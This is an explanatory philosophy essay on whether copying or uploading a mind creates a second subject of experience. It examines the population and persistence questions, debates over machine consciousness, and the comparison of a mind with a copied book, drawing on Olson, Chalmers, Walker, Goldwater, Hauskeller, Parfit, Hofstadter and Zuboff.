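# Whether copying a mind creates a second subject of experience, and what the comparison with a copied book shows

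## Two questions about a copied mind: how many subjects, and which person

Philosophers of mind and personal identity often use imaginary copies of people. The copy may be a second living brain that matches the first down to its cells and connections, or a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would, called a whole brain emulation. Nobody can yet make either for a human being, but philosophers discuss these cases because they separate things that always go together in ordinary life.

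In a simple case, a machine scans the brain of a woman named Ruth at noon, while she is under a light anaesthetic, and does her no harm. The machine uses the scan to build a duplicate of her in the next room, with a body just like hers and a brain in the same state as Ruth's at the moment of the scan. A few minutes later two women wake up. The one in the first room sees a red wall, and the one next door sees a blue wall. Both remember eating breakfast and lying down in the scanner, and if a nurse asks their name, both say "Ruth" without hesitating.

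Copying a mind raises two separate questions, which people easily confuse when they ask whether the copy is "really her". The counting question is how many subjects of experience there are now. The survival question is which of the two women, if either, is the one who ate the breakfast. Eric Olson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry, calls these the population question and the persistence question, and explains the difference with a play. The population question is like asking how many characters are on stage at one time, and the persistence question is like asking which characters from the opening scene are still there at the end.

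Someone could answer either question without being able to answer the other. If the two rooms have walls of different colours, counting the subjects seems easy, because somebody sees red, somebody sees blue and nobody sees both. But we still wouldn't know which of them is Ruth. Conversely, a friend of Ruth's might feel certain that Ruth is the woman in the red room and have no idea whether anyone is seeing the blue room.

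The women also cannot settle the survival question by reasoning. Olson describes a duplicating machine with an "in" box and an "out" box that look alike from inside. Two people wake with the same apparent memories, and each concludes, for the same reasons, that he or she is the original. In Olson's account only one of them is right, and neither can find out which unless the technicians tell them. Ruth's coloured walls would not help either woman unless she already knew the colour of the scanner room.

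### Identity, types and tokens

Part of the trouble is that "same" has two meanings. Two neighbours who "drive the same car" may each own a Honda Civic, or they may share one. If they own separate cars that are exactly alike, the cars are qualitatively identical. If they share one, the identity is numerical, meaning that there is only one car. Something can also remain numerically identical while its qualities change. An adult who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "that's me" is claiming numerical identity with somebody very unlike her. When people say that a man is "a different person" since his illness, they mean that he has changed, which, as Olson points out, assumes that he still exists.

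David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, applies the distinction to himself by imagining a twin whose brain and body match his own molecule for molecule. The twin has all his qualities but is not him. Chalmers would live on if someone killed the twin, but if Chalmers were the one killed, the twin's survival would be at best a consolation.

The related distinction between types and tokens bears on counting subjects. In *Types and Tokens*, David Liebesman imagines leaving his daughter a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" and asks how many words it contains. It contains two if he counts types, the repeatable words "remember" and "homework", and four if he counts tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906, using the example of the twenty or so occurrences of "the" on a printed page. They apply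 to minds too. When we say that pain is common after surgery, we mean the type, and each patient has a separate token of it.

Suppose Ruth and her duplicate both wake with a slight headache, and before either opens her eyes, it feels exactly the same to each of them. They then have the same type of headache. The counting question is about tokens, that is, whether there are two headaches or one.

### Subjects, streams and persons

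A subject of experience is whatever has an experience, such as a person with a toothache. A stream of experience consists of the experiences that a subject has together and in succession as parts of one conscious life. Someone at breakfast smells the toast, hears the radio and then burns her tongue on the coffee, all in one stream. Her husband across the table smells the same toast in another stream. The most convenient way to count subjects is to count one for each unified stream.

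The number of persons is a separate question. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom considers two brains in the same conscious state, and sets personal identity aside at the start to ask how many experiences there are. One might hold, he remarks, that a single person could have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or that two persons could share numerically one experience. So a philosopher who says that Ruth has woken up in both rooms, as one person with two streams of experience, does not contradict what Bostrom says about the number of experiences. She would disagree with someone who thinks that each stream must belong to a different person.

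An old proposal about survival, often attributed to John Locke, says that a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience she had. Olson objects with the example of a student who pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and in old age she remembers her career as a lawyer but nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. That is impossible, because if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. The test also implies that nobody has ever existed during dreamless sleep, because no one can remember any experience from that time.

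Philosophers repaired the proposal by broadening it to count any mental state that depends causally on an earlier one, not just memory. A belief that persists overnight because the sleeper already had it would qualify. They also allowed the connection to run through intermediate links. The result is psychological continuity, a chain of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits in which earlier states cause later ones. The old woman has forgotten the fine, but this chain connects her opinions and habits to the student's.

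Psychological continuity, as usually understood, requires that a person's earlier life cause the later memories. Alexander Pruss (2006), in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, gives the example of a being who appears in China by coincidence just after Pruss's death, with apparent memories of everything he did. That being is not psychologically continuous with Pruss, because nothing in Pruss's life produced the memories. Ruth's duplicate is different, because her memories of breakfast do come from Ruth's breakfast, by way of the scanner. Defenders of psychological continuity disagree about whether a scanner is the right sort of cause. Sydney Shoemaker allows that a person could move from one organism to another when someone copies the contents of her brain across, and Peter Unger denies it.

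The main accounts of what a person is differ over what has to carry on:

- On bodily or biological accounts, a person is a living human organism, or at any rate a body or a brain, and lasts only as long as that does.
- On psychological accounts, a person lasts as long as somebody is psychologically continuous with her in the right way, whatever happens to the original body.
- On soul accounts, a person is, or has as her essential part, an immaterial soul, and she goes where it goes.

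Philosophers disagree about which account is right. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned toward a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view, and 12 per cent a "further-fact" view, on which identity depends on something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. Each view has difficulty with Ruth's case. Biological theorists can easily say that Ruth is in the red room, but they have to explain why the memories next door don't matter. Psychological theorists face the problem of branching, because both people are continuous with the woman who lay down at noon and so both have a claim to be her. Pruss observes that believers in souls would find the story incomplete, because it doesn't say where the soul went.

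### Whether the duplicate is conscious at all

This report has so far assumed that there is a conscious subject in the blue room. Chalmers treats this as a separate question. He says that anyone who wonders whether she would survive a transfer into a computer is asking both whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be her. Most writers on duplicates assume that the duplicate is conscious and go on to ask whether it is the same person, or how many subjects there are. Bostrom, for example, stipulates that each of his two brains would give rise to an experience if the other did not exist.

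It is fairly safe to assume that a flesh-and-blood duplicate of Ruth is conscious, since any reason to doubt it would seem to be a reason to doubt that Ruth is. The same assumption about a computer model is contentious. It usually rests on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. On this view, pain is a state that bodily damage tends to cause and that makes its owner wince, complain and want it to stop. Anything with a state that plays that part, among other states that play theirs, is in pain. Simpler functions already work this way. As Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, calculators add whole numbers without the neurons that brains use.

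The step from functionalism to a conscious computer requires a further claim, that the organisation that matters is computational. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who rejects this claim, calls it computational functionalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and distinguishes it from functionalism in general. Someone could think that consciousness depends on what the brain does and that some of what it does, such as continuous chemical processes, is not computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that one can also accept computational functionalism and still deny that the digital computers people actually build could be conscious.

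In *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel lists Seth and the philosophers John Searle, Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who think machine consciousness is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all. Searle holds that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, as digestion is of the stomach. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a computer simulation of the stomach's chemistry digests nothing, because breaking down food takes real acids and enzymes. Seth makes the same point about weather in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, where he writes that a person is no more likely to exist inside a detailed simulation of her brain than a hailstorm is to break out inside the computers of Britain's weather service.

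Functionalists accept the examples but deny that they settle anything. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but notes that a simulated computer is a computer. Some properties belong to a thing because of its organisation, and a good enough simulation preserves them. He argues that consciousness is one of them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues similarly that although a film of a brain is not conscious, it does not follow that a machine with the brain's causal organisation would not be. Seth grants that a simulated brain would be conscious if consciousness were a matter of computation. The two sides therefore agree on this conditional but disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing, which further examples of simulated stomachs or storms cannot decide.

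A different objection comes from integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), conclude that digital computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a later paper on the theory, an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure were close enough to that of a natural brain. On this theory, whether the duplicate is conscious depends on how its hardware works, and running a perfect program on an ordinary computer would not be enough.

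Experiments may not be able to settle all of this. Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a patient in whom surgeons replace a part of the brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information in exactly the same way. The patient goes on reporting everything as before. Tests of consciousness ultimately rely on what people report and do, so no evidence could support the claim that the patient's experience has vanished merely because the chip is not alive. Klatzmann and Doerig allow for a testable version of the claim, in which living tissue can process information in ways that chips cannot. They describe computational functionalism as the dominant framework of recent decades, with the biological alternative gaining ground, and Seth calls his own position a minority view. On that view, if Ruth's duplicate is a computer model, the only subject is the one in the red room, and there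 is no other candidate for being Ruth.

### Exact sameness and the missing original

If the duplicate is conscious, two changes to the story make the case much harder to judge. One is to remove every difference between the women, so that both walls are red, the rooms are furnished alike, and the two brains match down to the last molecule and go on matching from moment to moment. We can then no longer argue that there are two subjects because one sees red and the other blue. The dispute is now over whether having two brains is enough for two experiences, which Bostrom calls Duplication, or whether the brains have a single experience between them, which he calls Unification.

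Exact sameness also complicates the question of survival. In a draft whose arguments he admits do not entirely convince him, Pruss imagines a computer that scans two people whose brains happen to be in the same state, destroying the brains in the process. To save space, it keeps one file and a note that there was another just like it. If an engineer later builds two people from that file, we cannot use their memories to determine which of them continues which original, since both sets are alike. We cannot trace them to separate records either, since both come from the same file.

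The other change is to destroy the original. Suppose the machine has to take Ruth's brain apart to read it. Chalmers thinks a procedure of this kind may become feasible first, with technicians freezing a brain and analysing it layer by layer. Only the woman in the blue room wakes up, so there is one subject to count, but whether Ruth survives has become, as Chalmers puts it, "literally a life-or-death question". Either Ruth fell asleep at noon and woke in the blue room, or she died at noon and a new person now remembers her breakfast. When there was also a woman in the red room, Ruth's family could call her Ruth and the other woman a copy. Now the woman in the blue room is the only candidate for being Ruth, although neither she nor the way the machine made her is any different.

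## The copied book

Some writers find the destruction of Ruth's brain less alarming than it sounds because they compare a mind to a book. When a library buys a new copy of *Ulysses* and pulps its worn one, it destroys some paper and glue, but nobody thinks it has destroyed Joyce's novel. If Ruth's mind is related to her brain as the novel is to the worn copy, then taking her brain apart harmed her no more than pulping the copy harmed the novel.

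Michael Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, sets out this comparison in order to question it. He imagines two editions of *Ulysses* with different covers, paper, page sizes and typefaces. The story is the same in both, and it would survive if somebody destroyed one of them. It doesn't need paper either. It could exist as an electronic file, as an audio recording, or in one person's memory, as in Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, where people learn whole books by heart to save them. Applied to minds, the argument runs:

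1. Two editions of *Ulysses* contain one and the same work.
2. The work survives the loss of either edition as long as the other remains.
3. A mind stands to a brain as a work stands to a copy.
4. So a mind survives the loss of its brain as long as there is a copy of it somewhere else.

Few people would dispute premises 1 and 2, which are only about books. Premise 3 is contentious, but it is easy to accept without noticing because "book", like "word", can mean either the type (here the work) or the token (here the copy). Hauskeller uses the example both ways. He first says that a mind exactly like his might still not be his, just as two copies of a book are two things. He then asks whether the example supports the opposite answer, since both copies contain one work. The example cannot support either answer until we know whether Ruth is more like the work or the copy.

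### A damaged manuscript and a stroke

Mark Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, uses the comparison to defend uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer. In his story, aliens offer you an undiscovered play by Shakespeare. You can have either Shakespeare's handwritten manuscript or a copy by one of his assistants. You would naturally choose the manuscript. Then the aliens mention that the manuscript is missing its last two pages, while the copy is complete. Walker thinks you should now take the copy, because the play matters more than the handwriting.

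In Walker's next case, the aliens tell you that you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours. You will survive, but with a poor memory, some loss of movement and much less intelligence, and you will have to give up academic work for something relatively mindless. The aliens cannot prevent the stroke. They can build a replica that is identical to you down to the molecule, except that its arteries are healthy, but only one of the two bodies may go on living. Most of the people Walker has asked would rather keep the replica.

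People might choose the replica to spare their families the burden of caring for them, or so that somebody could finish their novel. To rule out such motives, Walker stipulates that you are choosing selfishly, that you want to finish the novel yourself, and that if there were no replica you would rather live with the effects of the stroke than die. He argues that if you still choose the replica, you must think you will survive as the replica. He admits that this will not persuade some people who believe a person lasts only as long as her body.

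In an online discussion of Mark Walker's paper "Personal Identity and Uploading", one commenter objects that the choice doesn't show that the replica is the same person. People may think that some things matter more than numerical identity, and knowingly give it up for them. Walker's stipulations do not exclude that possibility. Even a selfish person might care less about being there herself than about somebody carrying on with her memories and plans, and choose accordingly.

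The two stories also differ in who is choosing. A collector who takes the complete copy of the play gets what he wanted, and the manuscript has nothing to lose by being discarded. In the stroke case, one of the two bodies on offer belongs to the person choosing.

Walker's main argument concerns a familiar objection to survival by copying. The objection is that survival requires numerical identity, and several replicas of one person are numerically distinct from one another, so they cannot all be the original person. Walker applies the same reasoning to *Hamlet*. If we are counting tokens, the copies are distinct, but the play can survive without its original token. Shakespeare's manuscript disappeared long ago and we still read the play. If we are counting types, the play does have to remain the same type, but the copies are all of one type, because your *Hamlet* and mine are the same play.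 Either way, the reasoning gives us no grounds for thinking that *Hamlet* has perished.

Mark Walker proposes that persons, like plays, have both a type and tokens. On his view, bodily accounts of identity are right about the token and psychological accounts are right about the type. If a machine destroyed Walker while scanning him and then built a thousand replicas, the original token would be gone, but the type would have a thousand new tokens. Choosing one replica as the real Mark Walker would be as arbitrary as choosing one paperback as the real *Hamlet*.

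Uploading saves the type but not the token. Walker thinks that both matter, so uploading involves a real loss, although the benefits might be worth it, as in the stroke case. The size of the loss can vary. He would be more upset if somebody stole his undergraduate copy of *Hamlet* than if they stole one he bought yesterday. Similarly, people whose bodies were replaced by a machine every night would have little reason to feel attached to a day-old body.

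Patrick Hopkins, whom Walker quotes, objects that exact similarity is not identity. Walker replies by asking whether he and Hopkins are reading the same play or two exactly similar plays, and finds the second description perverse. He adds that even if that description were correct, exact similarity might be all we want in a case like the stroke.

That last remark concedes a lot. Before the scan, Ruth wants to know whether she will see the blue wall. Walker can tell her that her token will end and her type will continue. But if the survival of her type means only that someone exactly like her will exist, she could accept all of this and still believe that she was about to die.

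### Fax machines, novels and paintings

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Jonah Goldwater (2021) draws a more demanding conclusion from the comparison. As a child he was mystified by his father's fax machine, because he couldn't see how a sheet of paper could travel down a telephone line, or why it was still there afterwards. The machine scans the marks on the sheet and sends instructions to a second machine, which prints the same marks on a new sheet. Only the information travels from one house to the other.

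Uploading a video works the same way. The server makes a new copy of the file, and the old one stays on the phone. So scanning Goldwater's brain, printing out the result and faxing it would send Goldwater only if he *is* the information and not the brain that stores it. Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, likewise points out that nobody can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph. To move a material thing, we have to move some of its matter.

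Goldwater argues against the reply that a letter is a material thing distinct from the sheet of paper and does get sent. Such a letter would be a very odd material thing, since it would consist first of paper, then of radio waves, then of paper again. On the way it would be invisible and weigh almost nothing. Since the first sheet normally stays where it is, the letter would also end up in two places at once.

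Goldwater then compares a novelist and a painter who both want their work to survive. The novelist should be content if people go on copying the novel, even if all the earlier copies perish. The painter would not be content with a copy if somebody had burned the canvas. Scanning a novel for Google Books preserves the novel, but putting a photograph of a painting online preserves only an image of it. Goldwater thinks this is because a painting is a concrete particular, an individual thing that is in one place at a time, while a novel is an abstract object. An abstract object, such as a number, has no location of its own and can have many instances, none more genuine than the rest.

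If uploading transmits only information, and information is abstract, then uploading can preserve a person only if a person is abstract too. An abstract person could have many instances, as a book can have many copies. Ruth and her duplicate could then be two instances of one person without being numerically identical.

This is a problem for the usual theories of what a person is, because they all treat persons as concrete. Souls and organisms are particular things, and according to Goldwater so are the persons of the psychological accounts, on which at most one of two duplicates can be the real one. He thinks those accounts seem to support uploading more than they do, because their best-known examples involve moving the thing that holds the memories. A surgeon transplants a brain, or, in Locke's example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's memories with it. These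 cases are like mailing a letter, which doesn't show that the paper itself could be faxed. Goldwater also denies that replacing a brain piece by piece is uploading, since nothing leaves the head.

Goldwater argues that anyone who believes in uploading has to defend the view that people are abstract objects, and that if no one can make sense of this view, uploading a person is impossible. He does not claim that the view is true.

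### Etchings and perfect forgeries

The contrast between novels and paintings goes back to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, he called an art autographic if even the most exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine. Only the painting that Raphael made in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*. Literature and music are allographic, meaning that an accurate copy of the text or score is as genuine as the original, so an orchestra that plays from a newly printed score still plays Beethoven's Fifth.

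If persons are like novels in this respect, calling the woman in the blue room a fake Ruth makes no more sense than calling a correctly printed *Ulysses* a fake, but if they are like paintings, she is a forgery, however good the copy is.

An etching can have many genuine instances and still be forged, a possibility that Goldwater's choice between the novel and the painting leaves out. Many prints of Rembrandt's *Self-Portrait with a Velvet Cap with Plume* can be genuine, provided they come from the plate he used, but an indistinguishable sheet from another plate is only a copy. If persons were like etchings, Ruth's duplicate would be genuine, because the duplicate's memories come from Ruth through the scan. Pruss's coincidental double in China would be a forgery. Philosophers who accept a scanner as the right sort of cause already treat persons somewhat like this, although most of them deny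 that there can be two genuine instances at once.

The contrast may also depend on what people can copy. Goodman's critic Gregory Currie imagines a "superxerox" that reproduces paintings molecule by molecule. Goodman could reply that painting would then be like etching, an art whose works have many instances but can still be forged. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead concludes that if perfect copies are possible in principle, we have less reason to think that a painting is a physical object. Others have argued that digital images destroy Goodman's distinction, but *Are digital images allographic?* (D'Cruz and Magnus 2014) denies this. Ruth's duplicating machine copies people as the superxerox copies paintings. The possibility of perfect copying does not settle whether a copy is genuine, even if we think of persons as singular only because no such machine exists.

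Even two novels with the same text may be different works. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a twentieth-century writer named Pierre Menard composes passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word, and the narrator treats them as a new work with a different meaning. According to the blog Aesthetics for Birds, philosophers widely accept that two distinct novels or pieces of music could match in every structural detail. If so, two editions of *Ulysses* contain the same work partly because both derive from what Joyce wrote.

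Hauskeller applies Borges's story to minds. He suggests that a copy of a brain might match it in structure and still have different experiences, or none. The Conscious Entities blog post *Downloading Hauskeller* questions whether the story carries over, because a sentence gets its meaning from whoever writes it. Two writers can therefore mean different things by the same words. But that meaning comes from brains, and there is no writer behind them who could make two matching brains differ.

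### Whether a person could be an abstract object

Several advocates of uploading say that people are abstract, although they usually use the word "pattern". The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggests that he is a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time. Olson takes this to mean that a person is something many objects can share, as all the English copies of *Moby-Dick* share a pattern of words. He grants that this view would solve the puzzles about making two copies of someone, since there would be one person in both. But he thinks the view is impossible to take seriously.

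He begins by asking which pattern he is supposed to be. His body has many, including the arrangement of his limbs and the flow of food through his gut. Only one thinker is in his chair, so only one of these patterns would be the thinker, and he has no idea what could single it out. Goldwater replies that ordinary objects raise the same sort of question. We can't say exactly which atoms make up a table, or whether *Moby-Dick* minus one comma is still *Moby-Dick*, but we don't conclude that there are no tables or novels.

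The question is harder for brains than for books. Another commenter in the discussion of Walker's paper points out that a text has a type only because people share conventions of writing, such as that spelling counts and the colour of the ink does not. If we found an alien messaging device and knew nothing about how it worked, we could only copy the whole object, because we wouldn't know which features belonged to the message. We have no such conventions for brains. Functionalists can answer that they don't need any, because the features that count are those that affect how the parts of the brain influence one another. That is a reason to copy some features and ignore others, but it depends on functionalism being true.

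Olson's other objection is that patterns don't change or do anything, whereas people fall asleep, wake up and think. When we move the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern does not become circular. He says a person could be an *instance* of a pattern, but so is every concrete object, and this doesn't explain how a person could get into a computer.

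Goldwater answers that some abstract objects do change, since an author can revise a novel and not just one copy of it. It isn't clear that this meets the objection, because Olson could say that the author has replaced one sequence of words with another, just as we replaced the square with the circle. To resist this, Goldwater would have to say that a novel is more than its words, perhaps something with a history. But then it would no longer be obvious that sending the words is enough to send the novel.

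His second answer is that even if abstract objects do nothing, the physical things that embody them do. Descartes held that he was an immaterial mind, but he could still have said "I can run fast", meaning that his body could. In the same way, an abstract Ruth might think or feel pain in the sense that one of her bodies does. But then the body feels the pain, and to know how many subjects of experience there are, we have to count bodies or brains.

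Parfit (1984) raises a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons*. A type that is abstract in the way a number is cannot stop existing, even if the universe is destroyed. He concludes that we could not possibly think of ourselves in this way. This is also a problem for Walker, who wants to upload people to save their types. If Ruth's type cannot stop existing, it is safe whether or not anyone scans her. Uploading could only ensure that the type still has a living token, and we would still have to ask how that token is related to Ruth.

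Parfit is responding to Bernard Williams, who introduced the idea of a person-type in *Problems of the Self*. Williams imagines a machine that prints off several people from the information in one brain. A room might then contain two Smiths and three Robinsons, which makes five persons if we count individuals and two if we count types. If a man loved Mary Smith as a type, wanting to be near her would be like wanting to hear *The Marriage of Figaro*. He would put up with a run-down Mary Smith who lived locally, just as an opera lover will go to a poor provincial production rather than hear no *Figaro*. Williams thinks that much of what we call loving a person would break down in such a world.

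Parfit agrees, and gives the example of fifty replicas of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. A man could love the type, but the type could not love him back, any more than the number nine could. One of the replicas might love him, and as they built up a shared history, he would come to love her and not the type.

Goldwater first replies that loving an abstract object is quite normal, since people love symphonies and not just particular performances of them. He then argues that if one person is a type, everyone is, so the lover and the beloved are equally capable or incapable of love. The first reply does not answer the objection that a type cannot love anyone back. The second removes the inequality, but it would also be true if neither of them could love. To show that they can, Goldwater has to rely on the idea that their bodies do the loving for them. He describes his replies as a way forward,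 not as decisive.

Walker misdescribes Parfit as thinking that the type matters and the token does not. Parfit thinks that what matters is psychological continuity, whatever causes it. If Mary Smith were replaced each year by a single replica and her old body destroyed, he thinks her lover's feelings should pass to the replica, who would remember their life together. He denies that this is loving a type, because the love follows one individual through one continuous history. *What Matters in Love* (2018) criticises Parfit for not seeing how far Williams's claim was about love.

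### The missing reader

Hauskeller objects that the analogy leaves out the reader. In his view, *Ulysses* exists only when somebody interprets the ink on the paper. He imagines two people who read copies of the book at the same moment and at the same speed, each so absorbed that they think of nothing else. Even if we call their minds qualitatively identical at that point, he says, it would be strange if two people became one simply because they had started to think alike. If they were distinct to begin with, they remain distinct when their thoughts coincide.

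He concludes that a mind needs a self, as a book needs a reader, and that two selves could conceivably have the same mind, just as two readers can have the same book. Uploading might then copy everything in Ruth's mind without transferring Ruth herself, because only information can be copied and the self is not information.

The post on Conscious Entities objects that two people reading the same book do not have the same mental contents. One may have been to Dublin, and the other may be reading in a second language. The post still accepts the general point that two minds with identical contents need not be one mind. But real readers differ in so many ways that almost any theory will count them as two people, so the example gives us no special reason to believe in a self apart from memories, character and body.

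Such a self is hard to make sense of. One commenter under the post compares it to keeping the identity of a red rubber ball while taking away the colour, the rubber and the round shape. The author responds by asking what such a self would be worth even if it existed. He imagines a choice between keeping your bare identity but receiving a stranger's memories, opinions and tastes, and losing your identity but leaving behind someone with your memories, opinions and tastes. He suspects that some people would choose the second. Arnold Zuboff, whom Hauskeller discusses, denies that there are separate selves and holds that every mind has the same one.

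The comparison also has a problem, because a reader is a separate being who brings a mind to the book. If a mind needed such a reader, the reader's own mind would need another reader, and so on. Hauskeller avoids this regress by calling the self a particular "appropriation" of the mind, but this doesn't explain much. A functionalist can say that a working brain needs no reader, because its activity already is the reading. Hauskeller himself says that awareness is not information but a way of processing it. If that is right, a duplicate brain that processes information in the same way should be aware too, though this leaves open whose awareness it is.

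Goldwater considers a related worry, that faxes and paintings make poor comparisons because they have no point of view. Many philosophers think a person can imagine, from the inside, waking up in a different body, and he is willing to suppose that this could really happen. He says it still wouldn't make uploading possible, because a mind that moved from one body to another might be a concrete thing that is in only one place at a time. Similarly, people can post a sheet of paper without being able to fax it. He adds that not even God could put one concrete mind into several bodies at once.

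### One work, three copies, two readings

Suppose three copies of *Ulysses* are on a table. Two people each pick one up and read it in step, word for word, while the third copy stays shut. There is one work, three copies and two readings, and these counts don't conflict because works, copies and readings are different things.

A conscious experience, such as a headache, is like a reading of a book in that it starts at a certain time, lasts for a while and happens to somebody. It doesn't seem to be like the work, which is a type, as is the kind of headache that Ruth and her duplicate had in common, because a type has no date. It doesn't seem to be like a copy either, because a copy is an object that can sit in a drawer.

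If experiences are like readings, we cannot count them by counting works, because one work can have many readings or none. Premise 3 would then be wrong about experience. Ruth's opinions, her jokes and her soup recipe may well be related to her brain as a novel is to a printed copy, and a good enough copy of her brain would save them. Anyone who cares about what Ruth knew has reason to be glad of that. But the analogy supports only the claim that content can outlast the thing that carries it.

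The comparison with a copied book doesn't show that the copy of a mind has any experiences. The closed *Ulysses* contains every word of the novel even though nobody is reading it. Whether a computer model of Ruth is like the closed book or the open ones depends on what it takes for a mind to be running, and we can't learn that from the words on the page.

The comparison with a copied book also doesn't establish how many subjects there are. We can easily count two readings at the table, but only because we can see two people there, with different faces and different childhoods. Two brains that matched in every respect would have no such differences, so the comparison doesn't help us choose between Duplication and Unification.

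The comparison also leaves open whether the original person goes on. Suppose one reader stops at page 200 and a friend continues from there. The story continues without a gap, but the first reader doesn't find out what happens on page 201. On the other hand, when dozens of people take turns at a marathon public reading of *Ulysses*, we would normally call it one reading, because each speaker takes over from the last. The woman in the blue room has taken over from Ruth in this way, since she remembers the breakfast and means to keep Ruth's appointments. She may be the same reader returning after a short break, or a new reader starting where Ruth stopped.

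## A brain written down in a book

Nobody expects a copy of *Ulysses* to have experiences, because it tells a story rather than describing a brain. Douglas Hofstadter imagined a book that does describe one in his dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", which appeared in *The Mind's I*, an anthology he and Daniel Dennett published in 1981. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a book that records how every neuron in Albert Einstein's brain responds to the others. Anyone patient enough to follow the book's rules by hand could ask it a question and work out what Einstein would have replied.

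### One question and one answer

Suppose a clerk named Tom wants to ask whether Einstein still plays the violin. In a simplified version of the procedure, he would do the following:

1. He uses a table to find out which nerve cells in Einstein's ears the sounds of the question would have set off.
2. He turns to the pages for the neurons those cells connect to. Each page gives the strength of the incoming connections and the total that makes the neuron fire. Say one neuron needs 0.8 and has three connections, worth 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. If only the first two are active, the total is 0.9 and Tom marks the neuron as firing. If all three are active, the total is 0.6 and he leaves it blank.
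3. When he has done this for every page, he starts again at the beginning, using the marks from the last pass as the new inputs.
4. Brains change as they work, so some rules tell him to rub out the strength of a connection and pencil in another. Thanks to these changes, a later reply can take account of this question.
5. After many passes, marks appear on the pages for the neurons that control the tongue, lips and throat. Tom looks up the sounds they would have produced and reads out: "Badly, but every day."

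A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At one page per neuron and one minute per page, a single pass through the book would take Tom about 160,000 years without sleep. If each pass represents a thousandth of a second of brain activity, an answer lasting two seconds would take him over 300 million years. Some people think that a process this slow could not be conscious, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* lists physical time among the objections to conscious computers. But an algorithm is usually defined by its steps, not by how long they take, so a computational functionalist who insists on speed is adding to the theory.

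If there is an experience here, it isn't obvious what has it. The book seems a poor candidate, since before Tom arrived it was as inert as the closed *Ulysses*. Tom has experiences, but not Einstein's. He may be bored while the marks correspond to Einstein's delight in Mozart, and he needn't know any German or even whose brain it is. Nor is he the reader Hauskeller found missing in the comparison with a novel, since he reads numbers and never comes across Einstein's thoughts.

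John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, involves a man in a position like Tom's. He knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his answers satisfy the people outside the room. Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Functionalists reply that Tom's ignorance of German matters no more than the fact that no single neuron in Einstein's brain understood it. On their view, the experience belongs to the whole process, in which Tom does what chemistry did in Einstein's brain.

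Many people find this incredible, and Ned Block devised a similar case to exploit that reaction. *Some puzzles concerning relations between minds, brains, and bodies* (Grush, 2016) describes the case, in which the population of China interacts in a way that duplicates the functional structure of one human brain. It seems odd that a country could have a headache that none of its citizens has, but someone who had never heard of brains would find it just as odd that a kilogram or so of wet cells could have one.

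Hofstadter sides with the process. In an exchange that Tal Cohen published on his website, he says that wherever a person's pattern exists in fine enough detail, it is "the soul itself" and not a "mere simulation" of it. He thinks simulating something and fully realising it differ only in degree. A cruder edition of the book, with one page for every thousand neurons, might then be Einstein to a lesser degree. Someone could also accept that Tom's work produces an experience but deny that it is Einstein's, since whether Einstein survives is a separate question.

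### Zuboff's scattered brain

Hofstadter keeps the organisation of the neurons without the neurons themselves, whereas Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, from the same anthology, keeps the neurons and gradually removes their organisation. A disease is destroying all of a rich young man's body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and make its neurons fire as they would if he were, for instance, looking through a hole in the ice of a frozen pond. They believe that the pattern of neural activity determines what he experiences, so they expect him to enjoy the view as much as if he were there.

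One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in half. The scientists decide to repair it with technology, and a gloomy colleague named Cassander warns that they keep giving up things the experience might need.

| What the scientists do or propose | What they stop requiring |
|---|---|
| Connect the halves with wires | That the parts are close together |
| Give each half a cartridge that plays the impulses the other half would have sent | That the parts affect one another |
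| Run one half today and the other tomorrow | That the parts are active at the same time |
| Ignore which way the halves face | That the parts keep their spatial arrangement |
| Use one neuron in place of all others of its type | That each neuron keeps its own role |

The scientists drop the wires because signals would take slightly longer to cross than they did in the intact brain. Radio would also cause a delay, so they use cartridges, which let each half run without waiting for the other. Over the next ten centuries, so many people want to join in that each neuron eventually has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. By then the attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, though none asks why order should matter if nothing else does.

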